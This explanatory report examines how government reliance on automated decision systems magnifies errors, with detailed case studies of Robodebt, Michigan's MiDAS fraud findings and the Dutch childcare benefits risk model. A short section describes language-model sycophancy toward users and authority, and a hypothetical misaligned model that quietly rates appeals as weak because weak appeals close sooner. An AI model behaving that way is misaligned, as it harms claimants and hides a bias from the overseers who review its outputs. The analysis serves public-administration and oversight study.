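# How government dependence on AI administration magnifies the effects of model misbehavior

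## Technical risk, structural risk and the administrative state

Public administration is the part of government that applies general laws to particular people and cases. Its agencies grant pensions, refuse licenses, demand repayment of overpaid benefits, pay for surgery and award contracts. Computers have done part of this work for decades. *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the Australian office that investigates complaints about federal agencies, describes systems that can make a decision, recommend one to an official, summarize a file, or supply facts by matching one database against another. Some systems only apply a formula from a statute. Others learn patterns from data, and in the past few years agencies have added language models, which read and write ordinary text.

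All of these systems sometimes go wrong. Model misbehavior means any output that departs from what the agency or the law requires, whatever the reason. The resulting harm varies widely. An official may correct a wrong output in a minute, or the same kind of output may lead to thousands of debt notices. State capacity may explain part of the difference. It is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, and it includes the staff, records and skill to notice and repair mistakes. Dependence may also explain part of it. An agency is dependent when it can no longer do a task, or check it, at the needed volume without the system.

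The harm from a government AI system's error could depend on the error itself, including its kind, its frequency and how hard it is to detect, or on how the institution using the system handles its output. Analysts often treat these as two risks, with different experts and remedies. If the risks are separate, a government could address one and leave the other for later, but if they aren't, improving only the model or only the agency may achieve little.

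### The last step in a causal chain

In the late 2010s, analysts commonly divided AI risks into two categories. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, for instance to make convincing fake videos. Accident risk, or technical risk, is the possibility that a system behaves in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) objected that both categories focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Remedies then target that step too. Governments write ethical guidelines and punish culprits, and engineers make software more robust, although the chain that led to the harm may be much longer and offer more places to intervene.

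The two political scientists wanted to add a third, structural perspective. Structural risk comes from incentives, institutions and the surrounding situation. They propose recognizing it by imagining that one person had behaved differently, such as a malicious user lacking a motive or an engineer taking more care. In many situations, they argue, the level of risk would stay roughly the same. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

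Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 account, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but anyone in those jobs would have faced the same pressures.

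If one engineer had left the brake on, that victim might well have survived, so the counterfactual for the single crash points to an individual. It points to structure only when applied to how likely such crashes were in a company under that much pressure. Similarly, in a government agency, the change that would have prevented one wrongful debt may differ from the change that would have kept the number of wrongful debts low.

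Zwetsloot and Dafoe also argue that existing structures shape how people build and use technology, just as technology changes structures. An agency changes its own structure when it installs a system and then lets its experienced staff go, and a savings target may be why it barely tested the system. More recent classifications also cover this kind of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with institutional dependence under systemic risks, according to the summary in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026).

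### Systematic error, sycophancy and misalignment

Systematic errors are correlated, which means they recur in similar cases because the cases share a rule, a dataset or a model. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from benefits. A rule that refuses anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment looks neutral, yet it may shut out women who have taken maternity leave. The software applies the rule as written and will refuse every such woman until somebody changes the rule, whereas a careless clerk's mistakes affect only that clerk's own cases.

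Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user believes or seems to want. If a caseworker types that a claim looks fraudulent, the model may return a summary that dwells on the suspicious details. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related example from a test of AI systems on administrative determinations, in which a system sent a case back for reconsideration when it should have upheld the original decision. The case involved a strong declaration of urgency, and a checking step inside the system had flagged "authority sycophancy" as a serious vulnerability. One test case cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows what a reviewer would have to look for.

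A model is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, and this can be hard to see in any one output. Suppose training has rewarded a model for closing files, and an agency then uses it to rate appeals by merit. The model might rate borderline appeals as weak slightly too often, because weak appeals close sooner. Each rating would look defensible, and only a comparison across thousands of appeals would reveal the bias. This example is hypothetical, and most of the evidence on hidden misalignment comes from experiments rather than from agencies.

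### The path of a decision

An administrative decision passes through data, output, human review, enforcement, record, appeal and audit. An error can enter at any stage, and people at later stages may catch it or make it worse.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how a wrong fact might pass through Avola, a Dutch tool that supports caseworkers' decisions. The tool might receive an outdated fact because a citizen has not updated their details or a server fault has left an old entry in place. At this stage the error is easy to fix, since only one database entry is wrong. The tool then applies the law correctly to the wrong fact, and the result looks like any other.

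The next check is human review, in which a person examines a system's output before or after it takes effect. According to the official description of Avola, the caseworker always has the final say. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt, weakens this check. According to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, caseworkers may be especially trusting of the tool because they see it as simply implementing the law and therefore free of data problems. Reviewers also need some sign that a case deserves a second look. In tests reported in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, two comparison systems got five and six cases wrong, and all of those decisions went through unflagged. The main system also made mistakes, but it sent each one to a human reviewer. Systems with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in whether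 they flag their errors for review.

Enforcement is when the output directly affects people. The agency stops a payment, sends a debt notice, refuses a treatment or dispatches officers. Some of these acts are harder to undo than others, which is why the Commonwealth Ombudsman wants closer scrutiny and an advance repair plan for decisions that could seriously harm people.

The record is the file of facts, reasons and steps behind a decision. Reviewers rely on it before the decision and tribunals afterward, so a gap can mislead both. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that automated welfare and fraud systems exert much of their influence through how they assemble this file, because whatever a system leaves out narrows the options before any human sees them. It proposes keeping a log of what the system searched and excluded, alongside the sources it cited.

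An appeal lets the affected person contest a decision if they know about it, understand the reasons for it and have time to fight it. Winning may correct only that one decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that when one of thousands of human adjudicators is biased, reversing a single decision does little to improve the system, and probably little to change that adjudicator's later decisions. The paper takes this as an argument for centralized AI, which an agency could evaluate and correct as a whole. That benefit depends on someone using the result of the appeal to correct the system. If the agency pays the successful appellant but leaves the rule unchanged, the error continues to affect everyone who did not appeal.

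Auditors can spot a systematic error more easily because they look across many cases at once. Detection time is how long such an error runs before the agency corrects its cause. If the agency makes decisions at a steady rate, the number of people affected grows in proportion to detection time. An error that affects 200 new cases a week will have affected 2,600 after three months and 10,400 after a year. The Commonwealth Ombudsman therefore asks agencies to have a way to measure the scale of an error and repair it proactively, which includes finding the people who never complained.

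### Rules, scores and language models

Rystrøm and colleagues classify government AI as hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose or agentic. Three broader categories (fixed rules, learned risk scores and language models) are enough to trace most wrong decisions through an agency.

When a computer applies a fixed rule written by people, the same facts give the same answer every time, and an expert can trace that answer to a line of code. Tracing can still be hard, because thousands of intersecting rules may be more than anyone can keep in mind.

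A learned risk score is based on past cases with known outcomes, such as claims that investigators found to be fraudulent. A program works out which combinations of features went with that outcome and gives each new case a number, and the agency might then investigate the cases above a cutoff. If investigators searched one neighborhood harder than others, the data will contain more recorded fraud from that neighborhood, and investigators who follow the score will return there. A person can read some of the models that produce these scores, but others combine features in ways that even specialists cannot follow.

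*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) describes how a language model produces text. The model splits the input into tokens, or common word fragments, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It then samples one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same file may therefore yield different answers on different runs, and a fluent answer may be plausible but wrong.

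A language model also follows its instructions less reliably than a rule-based system follows its code. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, evaluated a state-funded Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. When they put a list of trusted websites in the model's instructions, the share of citations that went to those sites rose only from 12% to 21%. A hard-coded filter would have blocked every other site. Agentic systems, which can take actions such as changing a record or sending a letter, may also produce an output and enforce it in one step, with no room for review.

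Many of the best-documented failures of automated government involve fixed rules or fairly simple scores, so their lessons apply only partly to language models. Findings about what happens after the output carry over best, because a debt notice has the same appeal deadline and is handled by the same overstretched staff whether a formula or a language model produced the figure. Findings about the system itself carry over less well, and researchers often overlook this. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers on AI in public administration and found that 41% drew broader conclusions than the systems they had studied could support.

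Once an agency finds a bad rule, it can list every case that met the rule's conditions. A language model's errors may vary from run to run and follow no written rule, so it is harder to identify everyone they harmed. Language models also reach decisions that rules handle badly, because they will produce an answer even when the question calls for judgment, such as whether somebody is a fit and proper person or has made reasonable efforts. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), guidance for people who prepare Australian legislation, gives both examples and warns that the risk of automation rises with the human judgment a decision requires. Language models can also be sycophantic, a fault with no counterpart in a fixed formula. They do have at least one advantage, which is that they can read the letter in which a claimant explains that the data are wrong.

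### Government use in 2026

The United States publishes an annual inventory of its civilian agencies' AI uses. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released the latest edition, covering 2025, in April 2026. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that it lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth since 2024 at 69%, while Global Government Forum starts from a lower 2024 total and gets 105%. Some of the rise is only a change in reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but the agency told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

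Language models have nevertheless spread quickly. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, counted 32 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024. An OMB official said at a conference covered by FedScoop that in 2025 more than three quarters of the major agencies had given a leading chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The federal inventory of AI uses understates such use because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify many ordinary commercial products in bulk instead of listing each one.

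Agencies classed 445 of the listed uses as "high-impact", which means the AI's output serves as the principal basis for a consequential decision. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk controls. The label is narrow, because an AI summary that a caseworker reads before signing may shape the decision without being its principal basis. Agencies also exempted 110 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the Small Business Administration's inspector general told the agency in September 2026 to classify such uses better.

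Military and intelligence uses fall outside the inventory. GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, found that the Defense Department had reported 378 uses internally by February 2026 and that there were gaps in the workforce meant to oversee responsible use. Less is publicly known elsewhere. In a written answer to Parliament, *Government Departments*, the British minister Murray (2026) acknowledged that no single mandatory mechanism counts the tools in use. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wrote in *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) that organizations register only some of their algorithms and that incidents often stay hidden.

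These counts don't measure dependence. An agency might be able to stop using a drafting chatbot overnight, even one with 10,000 users, but a single eligibility system may have replaced the people who knew how to do the work. Contractors were involved in developing 72% of the deployed American uses for which Brookings had development details, so people outside the agency may hold some of the knowledge needed to repair a system. Fourie and colleagues advise governments to maintain their ability to work without the model and warn that relying on it can erode that ability.

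## Automated debts and fraud findings in Australia and Michigan

Between 2013 and 2019, two governments used simple computer programs to accuse benefit recipients of taking money they had no right to. The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, ran nationally. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to make fraud findings. Both programs applied fixed rules, and both could assign earnings from one part of a year to weeks in which the person had earned nothing. Inquiries and courts have since examined both in enough detail to trace the errors from the calculation to the seized tax refund.

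### Income averaging

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings, and the payment falls as earnings rise. The tax office holds only the total that a person's employers paid over the whole year. The Department of Human Services, which then ran the payments, wanted to use the tax figures to catch people who had under-reported their earnings.

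*Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on its investigation into six people involved in the scheme, describes how the department calculated debts. The department divided a recipient's annual employment income from tax records equally among the fortnights of the year, then compared this average with the income the recipient had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Where the average was higher, the department inferred that the recipient had hidden the difference and invited them to prove otherwise. If they didn't, it demanded repayment of the benefits that the inferred income would have ruled out.

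A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in total, then claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year and truthfully report no income. The program divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns them A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing, so they appear to have concealed A$13,000. The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. Under simplified rules, the benefit might be A$600 a fortnight and fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned. An income of A$1,000 would reduce the benefit to A$100, so the department would count A$500 of each payment as an overpayment. Over 13 fortnights the debt would reach A$6,500, although the person owes nothing.

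The error in this example comes from assuming that people earn evenly through the year. The tax data and the division are both correct. Someone who actually earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it would get the same demand for A$6,500, and in that case it would be correct. A third person who earned the whole A$26,000 during the 13 fortnights on benefits and reported none of it would owe A$7,800, the full amount of the benefits, but averaging would again produce A$6,500. All three people have the same annual income, so more accurate tax data would not have helped.

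Uneven earnings are common among people who claim benefits. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of 'income averaging' lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, an academic who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, explains that many recipients don't work standard full-time hours and that students are especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year start at different times. Whiteford warned of the flaw in 2017. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, his reaction then was that "they can't possibly have done that".

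### Who had to find the evidence

Averaging predated Robodebt. Earlier compliance work had also used tax data to find mismatches, as BTW Media points out, but the new scheme differed in its scale, its online process and its expectation that recipients would supply the evidence. A mismatch had previously given an official reason to investigate when the person had worked and what they had earned. Robodebt removed that inquiry and treated the mismatch as a debt unless the recipient disproved it. In the example above, one call to the employer would have shown that the job ended halfway through the year.

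Recipients often had to reconstruct events from years before, because the department pursued suspected overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the department's letters did not explain how a debt had arisen and, for certain periods, gave no contact number. The department told people to check the tax office's figures and submit payslips and bank statements online, and they often could not settle the matter by phone or at an office. Some people could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The department had markers for vulnerable people who should have been left out of the scheme or given more help, but it applied them inconsistently, and they often lapsed. When inquiries surged, it hired short-term employees who lacked the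 expertise to answer them.

The number of debts no longer depended on how many cases officials could investigate. According to *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a public inquiry, the government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, about A$4,000 each. It pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some of these people went without food and some died by suicide.

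### Warnings that changed nothing

A newly elected government established the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel evidence. Its report made 57 recommendations and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese quoted this passage in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day the report was released. The inquiry also found that the first legal warning came before the first debt letter.

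In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. In March 2015 a Cabinet committee approved the scheme, a savings measure that was one of 51 budget proposals in the same portfolio. According to the Royal Commission's findings, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces, the proposal mentioned neither the averaging central to the scheme nor the legal obstacle.

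Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016. The department paused the program in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. By then the government had a second piece of legal advice, from 2017. The Royal Commission found that this advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it. It also found that the Ombudsman was falsely told that the 2014 advice had concerned a different proposal, and that officials deliberately withheld the instructions that would have revealed the truth. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the program complied with legislation and policy, and the program resumed. *The Chancellor Trap* raises the concern that automated systems will narrow what reviewers see by leaving things out of the file, as officials did in this case.

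Recipients who appealed could win. According to Community Legal Centres Australia, the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed federal decisions, rejected the use of averaging in many cases. The department still kept averaging other people's income.

Services Australia, the agency that now runs the payments, dates the pilot to early 2015 and the end of the program to late 2019. The government announced in November 2019 that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The detection time was therefore more than four and a half years. The scheme continued for almost three years after the public criticism of 2016. It ended about two months after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging broke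 the law. Departmental lawyers had raised much the same problem in 2014, before the pilot began, but officials had found ways around their advice, so very little of the detection time was spent discovering the fault.

### Compensation and accountability

In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Then prime minister Scott Morrison apologized in June of that year. The first settlement was for A$112 million, but it predated the Royal Commission's findings, and lawyers successfully appealed it. On June 23, 2026, a Federal Court judge approved a further A$548.5 million. SBS News reported that A$475 million of this goes to about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. It puts the scheme's total cost to the government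 at more than A$2.4 billion, considerably more than the face value of all the illegitimate debts.

Those payments are due before the end of 2026, and Parliament passed a bill in September to protect them (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). Under the government's plan, the money is exempt from tax and from the income tests for benefits (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Without such an exemption, people wrongly found to have extra income could have had their compensation counted as income. The company that funded the class action is still disputing its own payout and took the matter to an appeals court in August (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

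Holding individuals responsible proved harder. The Royal Commission had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The anti-corruption commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence and prosecutors could not legally use key admissions made during the investigation.

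These findings complicate a purely structural explanation. If Cabinet had known about the averaging and the legal advice, it might have rejected the scheme or changed the law first, so one official's conduct may have mattered a great deal. But deception does not explain why the department continued the scheme after receiving the tribunal's rulings directly.

### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

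Michigan's program, MiDAS, went further than Robodebt because the state also used it to accuse people of dishonesty. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked in its ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by people the state agency had accused. The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on logic trees, which are branching sets of if-then rules. The agency wrote the rules, and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, turned them into software.

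MiDAS looked for discrepancies between what employers had paid and what claimants had reported. Another opinion by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in the same lawsuit describes how the system "spread" a person's income for a quarter evenly across every week, even if the person had truthfully reported no income for some weeks. Robodebt made the same error over a longer period. Under MiDAS, someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the eight without work.

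When the program found a discrepancy, it automatically sent a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper. Missing the deadline led by default to a finding that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant also stated that any false information was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS was not programmed to assess it. The agency's redesigned questionnaire no longer gave the facts behind the suspicion and did not warn that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud.

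Many recipients had no reason to expect such a form. Patti Jo Cahoo collected benefits in the first half of 2013. An examiner opened a fraud case against her in May 2014, and a year later the agency issued a fraud finding because she had not answered the questionnaire in her online account. She admitted periodically deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380, four times that amount. State law set the penalty at two to four times the overpayment, with the higher rate for larger amounts.

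Claimants then had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding too late because of errors in how the agency notified them. After the deadline, MiDAS demanded the benefits, the penalty and interest. If the person did not pay, it requested the seizure of their state and federal tax refunds, and if that was not enough, the agency garnished their wages. Appealing on time did not always prevent a seizure. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested promptly, but the agency seized his tax refund the following June, before it had properly reviewed his evidence. That September it declared its findings void, and it later returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

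### Staff cuts, lost records and penalty income

The agency shrank sharply in the year before MiDAS opened in October 2013. Wyant (2012), in *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees*, reported that the cuts would leave about 800 people, a loss of roughly a third of the workforce. DeSantis (2013), in *Employers expect little help from the state in battling phony UI claims*, gives the same share. The official reason was a drop in federal funding, not replacement by software. Federal money for administering benefits falls with unemployment, and Michigan's economy was recovering, as CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) explained. The cuts left fewer people to check the program's findings or explain them to claimants. In August 2012, as the layoffs began, the agency was already answering fewer than a tenth of the more than one million calls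 to its customer lines.

Full automation was also a choice, since the consulting firm CSG had suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions and that an examiner review each one. Under CSG's design, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the program, so agreeing would have been easier. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive. That hesitation may have protected many claimants, and a default rule had no equivalent.

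Faulty data made the default rule more dangerous. The agency had moved its records from a 30-year-old mainframe, and some were lost or became unreadable in the transfer. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press investigation that drew on internal documents and appeal decisions, describes a landscaping worker who had correctly reported quitting his job. The agency denied him benefits for that reason, and MiDAS then accused him of fraud, apparently without access to his report. The article also describes a claimant whose faxed form went into a separate filing system that MiDAS could not read.

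In a decision of April 29, 2014, an administrative law judge blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS, and in July another judge wrote that the system could not read some of the information in its cases. The agency did not stop the fully automatic findings until August 2015, more than 15 months after the April ruling. The detection time was about 22 months. As in Australia, people who appealed exposed the fault, but their cases did not lead the agency to fix the cause.

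False findings also brought in money. The state's fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget. This does not prove that anyone wanted false accusations, but the state could gain from an error until someone corrected it.

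### The 93% error rate

News reports often say that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time. The figure comes from a state review of cases that the computer had decided alone. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, the state first reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that the program had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965.

The agency then reviewed a second group of cases, which the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes as flagged by the computer and later involving agency staff and contact with the claimant. The agency published interim results for this group in May 2017, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and final results for both groups in August, in *Michigan's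 unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Results published | How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Computer alone (first batch) | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 | Computer, with some staff involvement (interim) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | Computer alone (final) | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 | Computer, then an investigator (final) | 22,589 | 44% |

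The August figures give the fairer comparison because they cover all the cases in which nobody had appealed, though they leave out the 4,955 that appeals had already resolved. If the first batch forms part of the 40,195, the agency reversed only about 74% of the other automated findings, so the early figure of 93% came from an unusually bad group. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor separately found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. People with strong evidence are probably more likely to appeal, so that figure cannot represent all cases either.

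In most of the reversed cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. The 85% is therefore a rate of false fraud findings, and the rate of false overpayment findings must have been lower. The agency was reviewing its own findings and had some reason to defend them, which makes such a high reversal rate more credible. But it also reversed findings for lack of proof when employers did not supply weekly wage records.

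The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that staff made a difference, but it doesn't show how large, because nobody assigned cases to staff at random. Investigators may have received the more suspicious files, and claimants whom staff managed to reach may have differed from those who had moved away. Either could have lowered the reversal rate even if the investigators added nothing. It is also unclear what "staff involvement" meant. The federal court noted that employees could make findings using the same logic trees as the program. An agency witness believed that an examiner had made the decisions in claimant Kristen Mendyk's case, but the log marked them as automatic, and the file had moved through its final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

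By May 2017 the agency had overturned 6,872 findings with staff involvement. In 72% of these, the original error was averaging wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed as evidence that someone had worked in a particular week. All other reasons together led to reversals in only about 13% of the 14,454 cases. A careful examiner who followed the agency's rule could therefore still accuse an honest person. Human review may have caught many errors caused by unanswered forms and missing records, but it offered little protection from a rule that the reviewers had to apply themselves.

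### Michigan in the courts

A federal lawsuit brought the first remedies. In early 2017 the agency agreed to a settlement that made the end of automatic fraud findings binding, as it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Michigan later outlawed fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. By August 2017 the state was refunding $20.8 million and had dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to Michigan Public (2017).

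Compensation did not receive final approval until more than eight years after the agency had switched off the automatic findings. Bauserman and others sued the state for taking their property without a fair hearing, and the state argued that nobody could claim money from it on those grounds. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that people may seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights when no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a right to sue. The third would have kept an older test and denied damages in this case. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records that the parties announced a $20 million settlement that October and that a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

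More than 3,000 people share the settlement, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, by their lawyers at Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers. They are a small fraction of the roughly 40,000 people the agency says it wrongly accused because of computer errors. The settlement covers only people who had to pay or lost tax refunds without a chance to present their side, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

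The case against individual officials failed in 2023, when a federal appeals court held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, reproduced on FindLaw, that two of the agency's supervisors were immune. A lower court had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, so only four plaintiffs were before the appeals court. Each had received questionnaires and notices months or years before losing any money. The judges held that no earlier case had clearly established that such forms were unlawful, and they did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

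### Unlawful policies and simple software

One can reasonably object that these were not AI failures, because officials chose unlawful policies and simple programs carried them out. Clerks with calculators would have produced the same false debts from the same averages. On this view, we can learn from these cases that governments should obey the law, but not much about systems that learn from data or write text.

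The objection is correct about where the errors came from. Robodebt doesn't show how often a language model makes mistakes, and neither program could be sycophantic or pursue hidden aims. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved a learned risk score, is closer to modern AI. A language model might even have avoided some of Michigan's errors by reading what claimants wrote or faxed.

Australian officials had matched tax data before Robodebt, but they had to investigate each mismatch, which limited how many debts they could raise. Automation removed that limit in both Australia and Michigan, and each government also made recipients responsible for disproving the result. The same arrangement would be just as dangerous if a language model produced the initial finding.

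Robodebt is also strong evidence that an easily detected error can do enormous harm. Anyone who knows school arithmetic can understand the averaging error, and lawyers, tribunal members and academics pointed out problems with it. Better tools for finding errors would have added little, because the people who could stop the scheme either did not hear the warnings or did not act on them.

MiDAS supports a different conclusion because part of its failure was technical. The harm came from bad data combined with a bad rule, so that a lost document led to a finding of fraud, a penalty of up to four times the debt and a seized tax refund. Transferring the old records correctly would have spared some people a false accusation, as would sending unanswered questionnaires to an examiner instead of treating silence as guilt, though neither change would have stopped the averaging.

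The two policies were also easier to end because they were illegal. Australia's Solicitor-General could advise that one method of calculation broke the law, and the government could then cancel every debt that relied on it. If an agency used a language model under a lawful policy, and the model's mistakes varied from case to case, lawyers might have no single rule to challenge.

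## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Amsterdam's abandoned model

Robodebt and MiDAS applied rules that people had written. From April 2013 to November 2019, Toeslagen, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority, instead used a learned risk score to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefit its staff should check. In the same years, the office's harsh treatment of parents who claimed childcare benefit caused a scandal that brought down the government. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and the accusations fell disproportionately on ethnic minorities.

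Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the model a small but important aspect of the scandal. Manual fraud investigations and an all-or-nothing reading of the law also ruined families, including many whose files the model never selected.

### How the model ranked applications

About 583,000 households received childcare benefit. The office paid it in advance, often before anyone had checked the claim, and recovered any excess later. *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains that this left the system open to abuse. One criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The government presented the risk model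 in 2013 as one of its measures against such fraud.

Every month, before the payments went out, the model compared draft decisions with past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and gave each draft a score between 0 and 1. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the junior finance minister to parliament, reports that the average score was 0.05 and that more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

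Analysts gave the model several dozen possible indicators, including income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and the distance between home and daycare. Training determined which indicators separated correct from incorrect applications, where the cutoffs lay, and how much weight each received. For example, if past errors were more common among parents who lived over 10 kilometers from the daycare, the model would raise the scores of applicants who lived beyond that distance. The indicators also strengthened or weakened one another's effects, so the ministry could not say afterward how much any single one had added to a score.

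One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and a "no" raised the score. The office had included it partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because staff had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality. Applicants with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. In 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. By then analysts had removed the indicator from the childcare model (in October 2018) and the rent model (after April 2019) because it had lost its predictive value.

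The model also got the same information from a less obvious source, the age of a person's citizen service number, which the office's documentation described as a way to determine how long someone had been in the country. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) acknowledged the link to nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses the term proxy for a feature that looks neutral but correlates with a protected characteristic.

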